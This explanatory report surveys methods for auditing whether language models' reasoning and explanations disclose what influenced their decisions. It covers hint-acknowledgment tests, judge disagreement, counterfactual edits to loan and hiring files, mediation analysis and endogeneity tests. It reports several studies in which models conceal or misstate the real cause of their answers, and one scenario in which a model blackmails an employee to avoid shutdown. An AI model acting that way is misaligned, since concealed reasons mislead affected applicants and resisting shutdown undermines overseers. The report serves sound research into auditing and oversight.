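The coding rule also affects which models look transparent. In explanations of unedited university applicant files, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cited the applicant's apparent minority status 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, which counts as disclosure under the rule.

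In Young's comparison, two judges scored the same 1,193 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and found acknowledgment rates of 74.8% and 94.8%, a 20-point gap due entirely to the judge. Young also includes Chen and colleagues' figure of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, which is not directly comparable because they used less explicit hints, possibly an earlier version of the model, and their own judge.

The 74.8% came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The 94.8% came from a procedure that first searched the text for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Only texts without a match went to a panel of three language models. For hints that cited a professor, 96.8% of answers across all the models matched a pattern, so the panel judged only the remaining 3.2%.

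On these hints, the two-step procedure found an acknowledgment in 883 cases where Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in only 2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.06 for these hints and 0.42 for hints about an automated grader.

Changing the judge can also change the ranking of models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the two-step procedure and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, rose from ninth to third. No human labels exist to show which judge was more accurate. Young recommends using at least two judges and reporting the range.

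### Differences between models and hints

*Lie to Me* uses the same answers to test twelve open models from nine developers. Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a wrong answer. According to the Sonnet judge, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer in both of Young's comparisons, but two comparisons are weak evidence of a trend.

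The rates don't rank the models fairly, because each rate covers only the questions where a hint changed that model's answer (1,308 cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 554 for MiniMax-M2.5). If hints change one model's answers only on hard questions and another's on easy ones, their rates come from questions of different difficulty.

Acknowledgment rates also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged a claim about their own earlier answer 35.5% of the time and a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, compared with 79.4% for an answer key obtained without permission. Young suggests that models find social pressure harder to acknowledge than rule-breaking. But under the two-step procedure, models acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other hint, so this pattern may be due more to the judge than to the models.

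### Reasoning text and final answers

These studies check the reasoning, but a loan applicant may see only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
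| Neither | 11.8% |

The gap between reasoning and final answers varied widely across models. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in none of its 819 final answers.

These figures overstate how much the models concealed. The models with the largest gaps often gave just a letter as their final answer, so there was no explanation to be misleading. The search terms also included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning.

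Cases where the final answer gives a different reason are more worrying. In a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported answer B, but the hint pointed to D. The final answer defended D with an argument about diluted urine that had not appeared in the reasoning. An auditor should therefore code the final answer separately and calculate the omission rate only for answers that give reasons.

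### Inserting a reason and asking about it

A lender might also ask the model afterwards why it made a decision. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations can be trusted. They asked three open models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had one item that nearly always appeared in the answers, such as Albert Einstein for the question about scientists.

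The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason for leaving Einstein out. The extreme version expressed hatred of humans, while the plausible version gave a milder reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. After the model produced its list, the researchers asked why it had not mentioned Einstein. An answer counted as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

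| Model | Item still listed: extreme | Item still listed: plausible | Disclosed: extreme | Disclosed: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The item appeared more than 99% of the time without the inserted sentence, so the insertion changed the lists. The models usually gave another reason for the omission, such as covering a variety of fields.

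DeepSeek-R1's figures need an adjustment. Hao and colleagues report asking a follow-up question about all 30,000 lists, which would include those that still contained the item. A model that listed Einstein cannot explain why it omitted him. If none of those responses counted as disclosure, the disclosure rate among real omissions was about 63% for plausible reasons (35.3 ÷ 56.4) and 7% for extreme ones. That would make the contrast between the two versions even larger. Models may be reluctant to repeat an offensive statement whether or not it influenced them.

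In this experiment, the reasoning text contained the true cause, and only the later explanation left it out. This is a reason not to rely on follow-up questions when the reasoning is available. An auditor who does ask them should check that the model's input still includes the earlier reasoning, because some chat systems delete it between turns and the model then can't report what it contained.

### Factors that nobody proposes

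Counterfactual prompting can find only the factors that someone thinks to test. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search helps, but it tests only factors that people suggest or that o3 proposes after reading 30 files. When they repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found an effect of gender every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

Proposing more factors makes each one harder to detect. In a separate test of 281 attributes on an older Gemma model, being female raised loan approvals by 2.2 points (p = 0.003). That result would have passed the Bonferroni correction for 16 attributes, but it was far from passing the correction for 281. An auditor with a few strong suspicions should test those first, on their own.

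### Edits that change more than one thing

To filter out edits that changed more than the intended attribute, Arcuschin and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, rate up to 100 pairs for each attribute on a five-point scale. They kept an attribute only if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5, which removed 42% of the attributes. For example, the edits meant to shorten a résumé also deleted achievements, and those meant to lower a school's prestige often replaced a bachelor's degree with a lesser one. A human rater's scores were within one point of GPT-5.2's for 80% of 75 sampled pairs.

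Some flawed edits probably got through. In the researchers' example pair for formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one wants a holiday with family. Gemma approved only the formal applicant, but either the tone or the mention of family may have caused this.

Even a clean edit can convey more than one thing about an applicant. For example, Spanish-language ability is a skill, but it may also suggest ethnicity. To separate the two, the researchers tried four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs for each combination of language and model. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests that ethnicity plays a part, although none of the effects was significant after correction for multiple tests.

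Comparisons like this are a good safeguard because they test a specific alternative explanation. Another safeguard is to rewrite the pairs from scratch. When the researchers did this three times for a set of hiring attributes, each effect kept the same direction, but one estimated advantage for women ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 points. An auditor who relies on a single set of edits could easily mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the attribute.

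### Artificial hints and real use

A planted hint is often a conspicuous sentence, out of place in an ordinary prompt, which may make it easier for a model to mention. Young concedes that the more explicit hints in *Lie to Me* may have raised acknowledgment rates. Real influences, such as an applicant's name, are usually less obvious.

An earlier study had found that reasoning models acknowledged artificial cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for a similar difference with ordinary attributes of loan applicants, comparing QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a standard model built on the same base. Their search excluded attributes that a model cited often enough in its explanations. It excluded 96 of the 99 attributes that affected the reasoning model's decisions and 104 of the 107 that affected the standard model's, leaving three hidden influences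 for each.

So the reasoning models' advantage disappeared, but the comparison is not sensitive. Many of the attributes were ordinary lending criteria, which almost any model would cite, and three hidden influences per model are too few to reveal a difference. An auditor is safest editing real files from the lender's records and using planted hints mainly to check that the test works.

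## Splitting an effect into the part through the reasoning and the part around it

Counterfactual prompting shows whether a factor changes the answer and whether the explanation cites it, but not how the factor changes the answer. A hint that favours B might lead the model to write an argument for B, which then produces the answer, or it might push the model towards B whatever the reasoning contains. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the effect goes through the reasoning and how much bypasses it.

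### Four combinations of prompt and reasoning

Let *x* be the prompt without the hint and *x_h* the prompt with it. The model writes reasoning *c* after the first and *c_h* after the second. The auditor then gives the model each prompt with each reasoning text and records how often it chooses the hinted answer. Suppose the results are:

| | Reasoning written without the hint (*c*) | Reasoning written with the hint (*c_h*) |
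|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint (*x*) | 10% | 30% |
| Prompt with the hint (*x_h*) | 20% | 50% |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are the model's ordinary behaviour, so the hint's total effect is 50 − 10 = 40 points. The other two cells mix a prompt with reasoning from the other prompt. They give the two effects:

natural direct effect = P(x_h, c) − P(x, c) = 20 − 10 = 10 points

natural indirect effect = P(x, c_h) − P(x, c) = 30 − 10 = 20 points

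"Natural" means that the reasoning is whatever the model wrote for that prompt. A controlled effect uses a text that the researcher chose.

The two effects add up to 30 points, not 40. The other 10 appear only when the hint and the hinted reasoning are both present, perhaps because an argument for B sways the model more when a professor also favours B. The share that goes through the reasoning is therefore 50% if the auditor swaps the reasoning under the unhinted prompt (20 ÷ 40), and 75% under the hinted one (30 ÷ 40). An auditor should report all four cells, because a reader can't tell from a single percentage which prompt was used.

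### Why the auditor needs no instrument

In a mediation analysis, the auditor chooses which reasoning the model reads, so a hidden factor can't influence both the reasoning and the answer, as it could in the loan audit. The auditor also doesn't have to code the reasoning, because the whole text is the mediator. Researchers can't give a person the thoughts they would have had without a hint, so mediation studies of people rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

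The auditor needs to be able to place text where the model normally reasons and have it answer from there. This is easy with an open model but impossible with many commercial ones. Pasting the reasoning into an ordinary message is a poor substitute, because the model may treat it as someone else's work and solve the problem again. Access to the probability of each answer also helps, since it replaces many repeated runs. Hao and colleagues' experiment with inserted reasons took 45,000 responses.

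Reasoning can carry a hint's whole effect without citing the hint, so an indirect effect does not establish disclosure. The Durbin-Wu-Hausman test can miss such cases. If the hidden factor in the numerical model worked only through the stated reason, it would still raise the score by 0.6, but both estimates would tend to 1.00 and the test would not detect it. Mediation analysis would detect the 0.6 effect, but only if the auditor already suspected the factor and could vary it.

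### Reasoning that carries a hint without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis to challenge the standard hint test. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the standard test labelled at least 80% of cases unfaithful because the reasoning did not cite the hint. For two larger models, the figure fell as low as 65%.

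They then measured both effects for reasoning that did not cite the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was positive for every small model on every dataset, and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger for the metadata hint, which simply gives the model the answer, and the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, had a negative indirect effect for the metadata hint, meaning that its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was gone.

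The black-squares result has a more mundane explanation. On one dataset, the squares switched Gemma 3 4B's answer to the hinted one on only 69 of 2,376 questions. Almost any change to a prompt will change a model's reasoning, and so its answer, on a few questions. If Zaman and Srivastava analysed only the switched answers, as seems likely, most of this effect would pass through the reasoning even if the squares meant nothing to the model. A control prompt with meaningless marks would show how many switches to expect from an arbitrary change.

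Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no explanation in words can cover a computation spread across a whole network. If an explanation omits the hint only because of this compression, they expect some of the model's other explanations for the same answer to mention the hint.

To test this, they sampled 128 responses per question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. If *c* of the *n* remaining responses cite the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses cites it is

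1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For the professor's hint, this reached almost 90% for Gemma with 16 responses, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. For the other two hints, extra responses made little difference to the small models.

Different citation rates could explain these results without two kinds of omission. In the single-response test on one dataset, Gemma's reasoning cited the professor in 17% of switched answers and the metadata in 0.4%. If every response had the same chance of citing a given hint, a set of 16 would include at least one citation of the professor 95% of the time and of the metadata 7% of the time. A low citation rate is therefore enough to produce the steep curve, and a near-zero rate is enough to produce the flat one. A citation somewhere in 16 responses also may not help a loan applicant,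 who gets only one explanation.

The judge is a bigger problem because it missed most of the real citations (its recall was 31%) and flagged false ones. Zaman and Srivastava's figures imply that it flagged 14 of the 100 responses they coded by hand, and that only five of those cited the hint, a precision of 36%. These errors nearly cancel out in the overall rate, since the judge found no citation in 86 responses and the human coders found none in 84.

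The judge's errors do not cancel out in repeated sampling, where a single false citation counts as success. The judge wrongly found a citation in 9 of the 84 responses that had none (11%). If such errors were independent, a set of 16 responses that never cited the hint would have an 84% chance of containing at least one apparent citation. Zaman and Srivastava consider false citations the less worrying error, which is reasonable for their other tests but not for this one. The mediation result is less vulnerable to these errors because it seems to rest only on reasoning that contained no hint-related words.

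### Earlier tests of whether the reasoning matters

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a large language model's answers depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off early, adding mistakes to it, rewording it, or replacing it with rows of dots. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three easiest of eight tasks, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. It also raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, while on the easiest task the model scored 96% with or without it. The dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered and not just the extra computation.

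These tests change only the reasoning, so they can't show how much of a prompt change's effect passes through it. To measure this, Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, altered each question. For example, they asked whether the god Poseidon resembles Neptune rather than whether he resembles Vulcan. They then paired the original question with the reasoning for the altered one, and the altered question with the original reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two older OpenAI models lost with each swap.

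| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School maths | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal questions | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

GPT-4's indirect effect on maths is less than half of ChatGPT's. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often identified the substituted reasoning as wrong and wrote a correct version. So an indirect effect may be small because the model detected the swap, even if its answers normally depend on its own reasoning.

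### Text the model would not have written

The main objection to all these methods is that the model would probably not have written the edited or transplanted reasoning for that prompt, so it may handle that text differently from its own reasoning. If so, the intervention changes the process it is supposed to measure.

Paul and colleagues provide some evidence that the indirect effect can depend heavily on which model wrote the reasoning, though not on every task. When ChatGPT read reasoning written by GPT-4 instead of its own, its indirect effect fell from 15.3 to 2.6 points on general knowledge and from 21.1 to 4.6 on causal questions, but hardly changed on maths (56.3 and 57.8).

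The kind of edit matters too. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in correct reasoning, deleted everything after it and made Google's Gemma 2 9B continue. The model then gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to task difficulty. But on the arithmetic problems in the hardest set, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with less than 25% for edits in words.

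Jia and Mu concede that their edits are unnatural, but reply that models increasingly have to work with text they didn't write, such as search results, other models' output or reasoning that a person has edited. This is a good defence for studying how a model handles such text, but an auditor wants to know what the model does when nobody interferes.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a convincing experiment has to change the reasoning while holding the amount of step-by-step computation fixed. In another of their tests, Zaman and Srivastava replaced a long chain with three dots, which removed the computation along with the content. An auditor who swaps *c* and *c_h* can limit this problem by pairing chains of similar length.

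### Resampling the model's own text

Resampling is the most direct way to address the objection. The auditor stops the reasoning partway through, has the model write many continuations, and keeps one that makes the desired point. The inserted text is then something the model could have written there on its own.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a scenario where a model can blackmail an employee who is about to shut it down. They inserted sentences that, for example, expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns, and compared resampled sentences with artificial ones, which were handwritten or taken from other runs. The artificial sentences had little effect on the blackmail rate. The resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. About a quarter of the artificial sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared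 with 11% of the resampled ones.

The comparison suggests that artificial edits can seriously understate how much the reasoning matters. But part of the difference may arise because a resampled sentence can contain more of the decision than a handwritten one. For example, a model may express doubt about its plan and drop the plan in the same sentence. Resampling also cannot test a reason that the model would never give.

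In the same study, Macar and colleagues traced a hint's effect through the reasoning, using 40 exam questions where a professor's hint made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of that chain, and had it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

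The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues added more of the chain of thought, with no single decisive sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, was 30% less common in reasoning written with the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint biases a real reasoning process rather than leading the model to invent a justification afterwards. If they are right, an auditor who searches the text for a false statement may not find one.

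This experiment lacks a useful comparison. Macar and colleagues chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, and such a chain would probably push the model towards that answer even if it came from a run without the hint. Also transplanting chains from unhinted runs that ended in the same answer would show whether hinted reasoning is unusual in this respect. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a chain of 50 sentences requires 5,000 continuations.

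Their hiring study is closer to the loan audit. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical apart from details such as the name, which suggested either a Black woman or a White man. Models almost never mention race or gender in such decisions. Yet differences in the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions across eight résumés, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. This figure comes from an ordinary regression, not from supplying text to the model, so anything relevant that the sentence categories missed could bias it.

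### When the model copies the final line

Reasoning often ends by stating the answer, which can distort the split. Suppose *c_h* ends with "the answer is B" in 50% of cases and *c* in 10%, and the model copies this line as its answer. Both cells in the right-hand column of the first table would then be 50%, and both in the left-hand column would be 10%. The entire 40-point effect would count as indirect, even if the hint had determined the answer before the reasoning began.

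Garcia (2026) demonstrates this danger in *The Last Word Often Wins*, using school maths problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same corruption cut accuracy only from 96% to 92%. The drop was about 19 times smaller, so most of the original effect came from the answer line rather than the working above it.

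Garcia then varied the working and the answer line separately:

| Working | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Mistakes in the working had little effect on accuracy when the answer line was correct. But when the answer line was wrong, correct working raised accuracy from 2% to 40% in the smaller model and from 5% to 35% in the larger one.

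The problem seems to lessen in larger models. Given correct working and a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line every time, Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. Wording may explain some of this decline, because the two larger models were given a less forceful version of the wrong line.

Removing the answer line can have unintended effects. In one version, Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then gave 94 of 100 answers with the sign reversed. An auditor would be unlikely to predict that from the replacement text, which is a good reason to read a sample of the outputs after any edit.

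Garcia recommends three checks for studies that corrupt reasoning:

1. Measure how often the model gets the answer right with no reasoning at all.
2. Record whether the reasoning states the answer, and where.
3. Corrupt every part of the reasoning in turn, not only the end.

For a mediation analysis, the auditor should also remove the stated answer from both texts before swapping them. The gradual rise that Macar and colleagues found is reassuring, because an answer in the final line can't explain a change that starts much earlier. But reasoning models sometimes state a tentative answer halfway through, so the auditor should look for those too.

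### Editing a form instead of free text

Some systems have the model fill in a checklist or scorecard before it decides. If the decision follows from the form by a fixed rule, an auditor who edits the form knows what the new decision should be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open models this way. In one task, the models marked chemistry answers against a list of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points. The table shows how often the decision matched the form, averaged over the twelve models.

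| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasize the gap between the first and last columns, which is about 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks. But the last column can never exceed the first, so a gap will appear even if edits do no harm. For example, if a model matched the form 90% of the time before the edit and 90% of the time after it, and the two were independent, it would match both times only 81% of the time. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, and it shows that consistency fell by 5 to 16 points on three tasks and rose by 19 on the other.

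The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the biggest drop on the programming task, from 74% to 17%. It could probably work out the output from the program and so ignored the edited steps. Ignoring them is sensible if the edit is a mistake but dangerous if a person has corrected the form and expects the decision to change.

The mismatch largely disappeared when the models passed the form's contents to a software tool that calculated the decision. A lender could go further and have ordinary software read the scorecard directly. A hidden factor such as religion could then affect the decision only by changing how the model fills in the scorecard, so the direct effect would be zero by design and the auditor could concentrate on the entries.

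### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internals can avoid editing text. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They recorded which features were active when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

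Across five open models and four datasets, removing the shared features lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of other active features, which had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the drop. Among cases with above-average overlap, 54% had an above-average drop, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, the reasoning text did not always mention the concepts that mattered.

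This avoids unnatural text, although removing features also puts the model in a state it would not normally reach. The larger limitation for an audit is that Wang and colleagues kept only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which excludes every case where the reasoning changed the answer. They also did not vary a hint, so they can't measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning.

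Another approach leaves the reasoning text in place but replaces the internal activity it produces with activity from a run without reasoning. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tried this in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The average score was 0.166, on a scale where 0 means the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning at all. The published results for individual prompts cover only eight prompts, four of which scored exactly zero, so the experiment shows how the method works but provides little evidence about larger models.

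## Comparing the methods on one simulated audit

The published studies are a poor basis for ranking these methods because each used different models, tasks and judges. The simulation of 400 loan files allows a fairer comparison, since its equations show exactly how each score arises.

### Four versions of the audit

In every version, the stated reason *s* has an effect of 1.00 on the score *y*, and the layout *z* is a valid instrument that shifts *s* by 0.5. The hidden factor *u* is an applicant trait that is always missing from the explanation.

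| Case | Score | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Factor affects reason and answer | y = s + 0.5u + e | s = 0.5z + 0.6u + v |
| B. Factor affects answer only | y = s + 0.5u + e | s = 0.5z + v |
| C. No hidden factor, coding errors | y = s + e | s = 0.5z + v, coded with error |
| D. Factor affects reason only | y = s + e | s = 0.5z + 0.6u + v |

In case D, the applicant's religion might lead the model to stress a steady income, and that emphasis then raises the score. The explanation cites only income.

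For counterfactual prompting, suppose the auditor suspects *u* and can raise it by one unit without changing anything else. For mediation analysis, suppose the auditor can also supply the reasoning, and that the model responds to supplied reasoning as it would to its own. The table shows the result each method would give with unlimited data.

| Case | Durbin-Wu-Hausman test: ordinary and instrumental estimates | Counterfactual prompting: change in score | Mediation: direct and indirect effects |
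|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 and 1.00 (detects) | 1.1 (detects) | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| B | 1.00 and 1.00 (misses) | 0.5 (detects) | 0.5 and 0 |
| C | 0.80 and 1.00 (false alarm) | 0 (silent) | 0 and 0 |
| D | 1.00 and 1.00 (silent) | 0.6 (detects) | 0 and 0.6 |

With 400 files, the endogeneity test would reject about 90% of the time in case A, 5% in cases B and D, and 53% in case C. The auditor therefore can't tell from a rejection whether there is a hidden factor or a careless coder.

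Whether the test should have flagged case D depends on what the auditor wants to know. The regression correctly estimates the effect of the stated reason, and nothing affects the score except through the reasoning. But religion still changed the score, and an applicant who read the explanation would not learn this.

Counterfactual prompting does best here partly because the outcome is a continuous score. With yes-or-no decisions, it would miss a factor that only strengthens an approval the model would have given anyway. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence by removing one piece of information at a time. It accepts this limit and counts information that only reinforces an answer as having no influence.

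It can also miss a factor whose effects cancel out. Suppose *u* raises the stated reason by 0.6, as in case A, but its direct effect on the score is −0.6. Raising *u* then leaves the average score unchanged, but the stated reason is still a misleading guide to the score. Mediation analysis would find both effects. The endogeneity test would also detect a problem, since the ordinary estimate would tend to 0.64 and H would be about 14 for 400 files.

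### Separating coding errors from a hidden factor

The auditor can largely fix the false alarm in case C by coding the reasoning twice. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, propose this kind of solution for political scientists who use language models to measure concepts such as an article's slant. They construct several measures of the same concept from independent parts of the data and use one as an instrument for another. The measures are correlated because they capture the same concept, but their errors are uncorrelated. When they applied the method to a study of gendered speech in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects grew by 50% to 100%.

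For the loan audit, two coders could score the same reasoning independently, with one set of codes as the instrument for the other. This removes the effect of random coding errors but leaves the effect of any hidden factor, because *u* influences both sets of codes. The auditor can then compare the result with the estimate that uses the layout:

| Case | Ordinary estimate | Second coding as instrument | Layout as instrument |
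|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, with the same coding errors | 1.04 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

A gap between the first two columns suggests coding errors, and a gap between the last two suggests a hidden factor. In the second row, the ordinary test would find almost nothing, but the second coding reveals both problems.

This works only if the coders make different mistakes. Two runs of the same language model on the same text will probably share some mistakes, such as counting every mention of income as reliance on it. A person and a model, or two models from different developers, would be a safer pair.

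### What each method costs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models on the same test. It works equally well for one model and two versions of each file:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of repeated answers to each version, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of answers per version. The term ω² is the variance of the true difference across files. The first factor gives 80% power at the 5% level.

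Suppose the auditor holds the stated reason fixed and moves *u* by one unit, which changes the score by 0.5. Under the model, this effect is the same in every file, so ω² is 0. Each answer has a noise variance of 1. With one answer per version, n is 7.85 × 2 ÷ 0.25, or about 63 pairs. If the effect instead varied across files with a standard deviation of 0.5, the auditor would need 71 pairs.

The endogeneity test needs about 300 files for the same power in case A, when the layout has a correlation of 0.5 with the stated reason. The 63 pairs take 126 answers, plus the reasoning that the auditor holds fixed, so the two methods differ less in answers than in files. Averaging four answers per version would reduce the 63 pairs to 16 with about the same total number of answers, which helps when files are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports a similar benefit on a real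 test of 164 questions, where averaging cut the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to 1 or 2.

If the reasoning can change and *v* and *e* are redrawn at random in each run, counterfactual prompting needs about 18 pairs in case A, 110 in case B and 61 in case D. Case A needs the fewest because the direct and indirect effects add together.

The methods differ much more when the hidden factor is weaker. The table shows case A with both of the factor's effects reduced by the same proportion.

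| Strength of the hidden factor | Pairs for counterfactual prompting | Files for the endogeneity test |
|---|---|---|
| As in case A | 18 | 300 |
| Half as strong | 86 | 4,400 |
| A third as strong | 200 | 22,000 |

The endogeneity test is meant to detect a gap equal to the product of the two effects. Halving both effects makes that gap a quarter as large, so the test needs roughly 16 times as many files. The same change only halves the sum of the two effects, which is what counterfactual prompting is meant to detect.

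This is a serious problem for the endogeneity test because the hidden influences found so far in loan and hiring decisions are small. If about half of the applications succeed, the 3.7-point effect of religion on Claude's loan decisions corresponds to a shift of about 0.09 standard deviations in an underlying score, compared with 0.65 in case A. For a factor that weak, the endogeneity test would need more than a million files. Given that roughly 14% of the pairs flipped, counterfactual prompting would need about 800 pairs, or about 1,850 after correcting for the 84 attributes tested. The endogeneity test is therefore realistic only for large hidden factors, such as a strong prior leaning or a memorized outcome.

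The number of files the test needs can also depend on the version of the statistic. Hahn, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Some Finite-Sample Results on the Hausman Test*, prove that four common versions always rank in the same order by size if the two estimates differ. The version that adds the first-stage residual to the regression is the largest, and Hausman's original formula with two separate error variances is the smallest. In case A, 80% power requires about 296 files with the largest version and 335 with the smallest.

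The auditor also needs a control variable for every other cited reason and recorded fact. *Testing Endogeneity with High Dimensional Covariates* shows that these controls reduce the test's power but leave its false alarm rate unchanged. Under its formula, each control adds about one file to the number required when the instrument is strong, so an audit with 100 controls needs about 400 files instead of 300.

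A lender is more likely to run out of real loan files than money, which is rarely the main constraint. Arcuschin and colleagues paid about $3,500 for 2.3 million answers to edited files, or 0.15 cents each, partly at discounted rates. Their whole study cost about $97 for each hidden influence it found. Answers with long reasoning from the latest models would cost more, but a few hundred would still cost little compared with checking the edits or defending the instrument.

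### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the auditor can name the suspected factor and change it.

| What the auditor can do | Suitable method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a named factor and supply the reasoning | Counterfactual prompting, then mediation analysis | Whether the model treats supplied text as its own |
| Edit a named factor but only read the reasoning | Counterfactual prompting, then the full-mediation test | How much of the effect bypasses the reasoning, if the test passes |
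| Name a memorized outcome but not remove it | Changes to the date or stated purpose, or a model trained only on earlier text | Whether background knowledge explains the difference |
| Rerun the model, with no factor in mind | Comparison of slopes within and across files | What the factor is |
| Read old records only, with no factor in mind | Durbin-Wu-Hausman test | What the factor is, and whether the instrument is valid |

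An auditor who can name and edit the factor should start with counterfactual prompting. It takes fewer resources for weak factors, and it directly shows whether changing the factor would have changed the decision, which is what an applicant would want to know. The auditor can then code the explanations to see whether they disclosed the factor's influence.

Mediation analysis is useful when it matters how a factor affects the decision. A reviewer may be able to correct the decision by correcting the reasoning if most of the factor's effect passes through the reasoning, but editing the text will do little to change the decision if most of the effect bypasses it, as in case B.

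Few outside auditors can do such an analysis on a commercial model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators typically have black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read outputs but not inspect the model's internals. Some developers also block the swap that mediation requires. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request changes an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. Anthropic says the restriction is meant to hinder distillation, or training another model on Claude's outputs. An auditor would probably need the developer's help to get around it.

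The full-mediation test from Kwon and Roth is a partial substitute because it requires only reading the reasoning. In the numerical model, however, the auditor would first have to group the reliance on income into a few categories.

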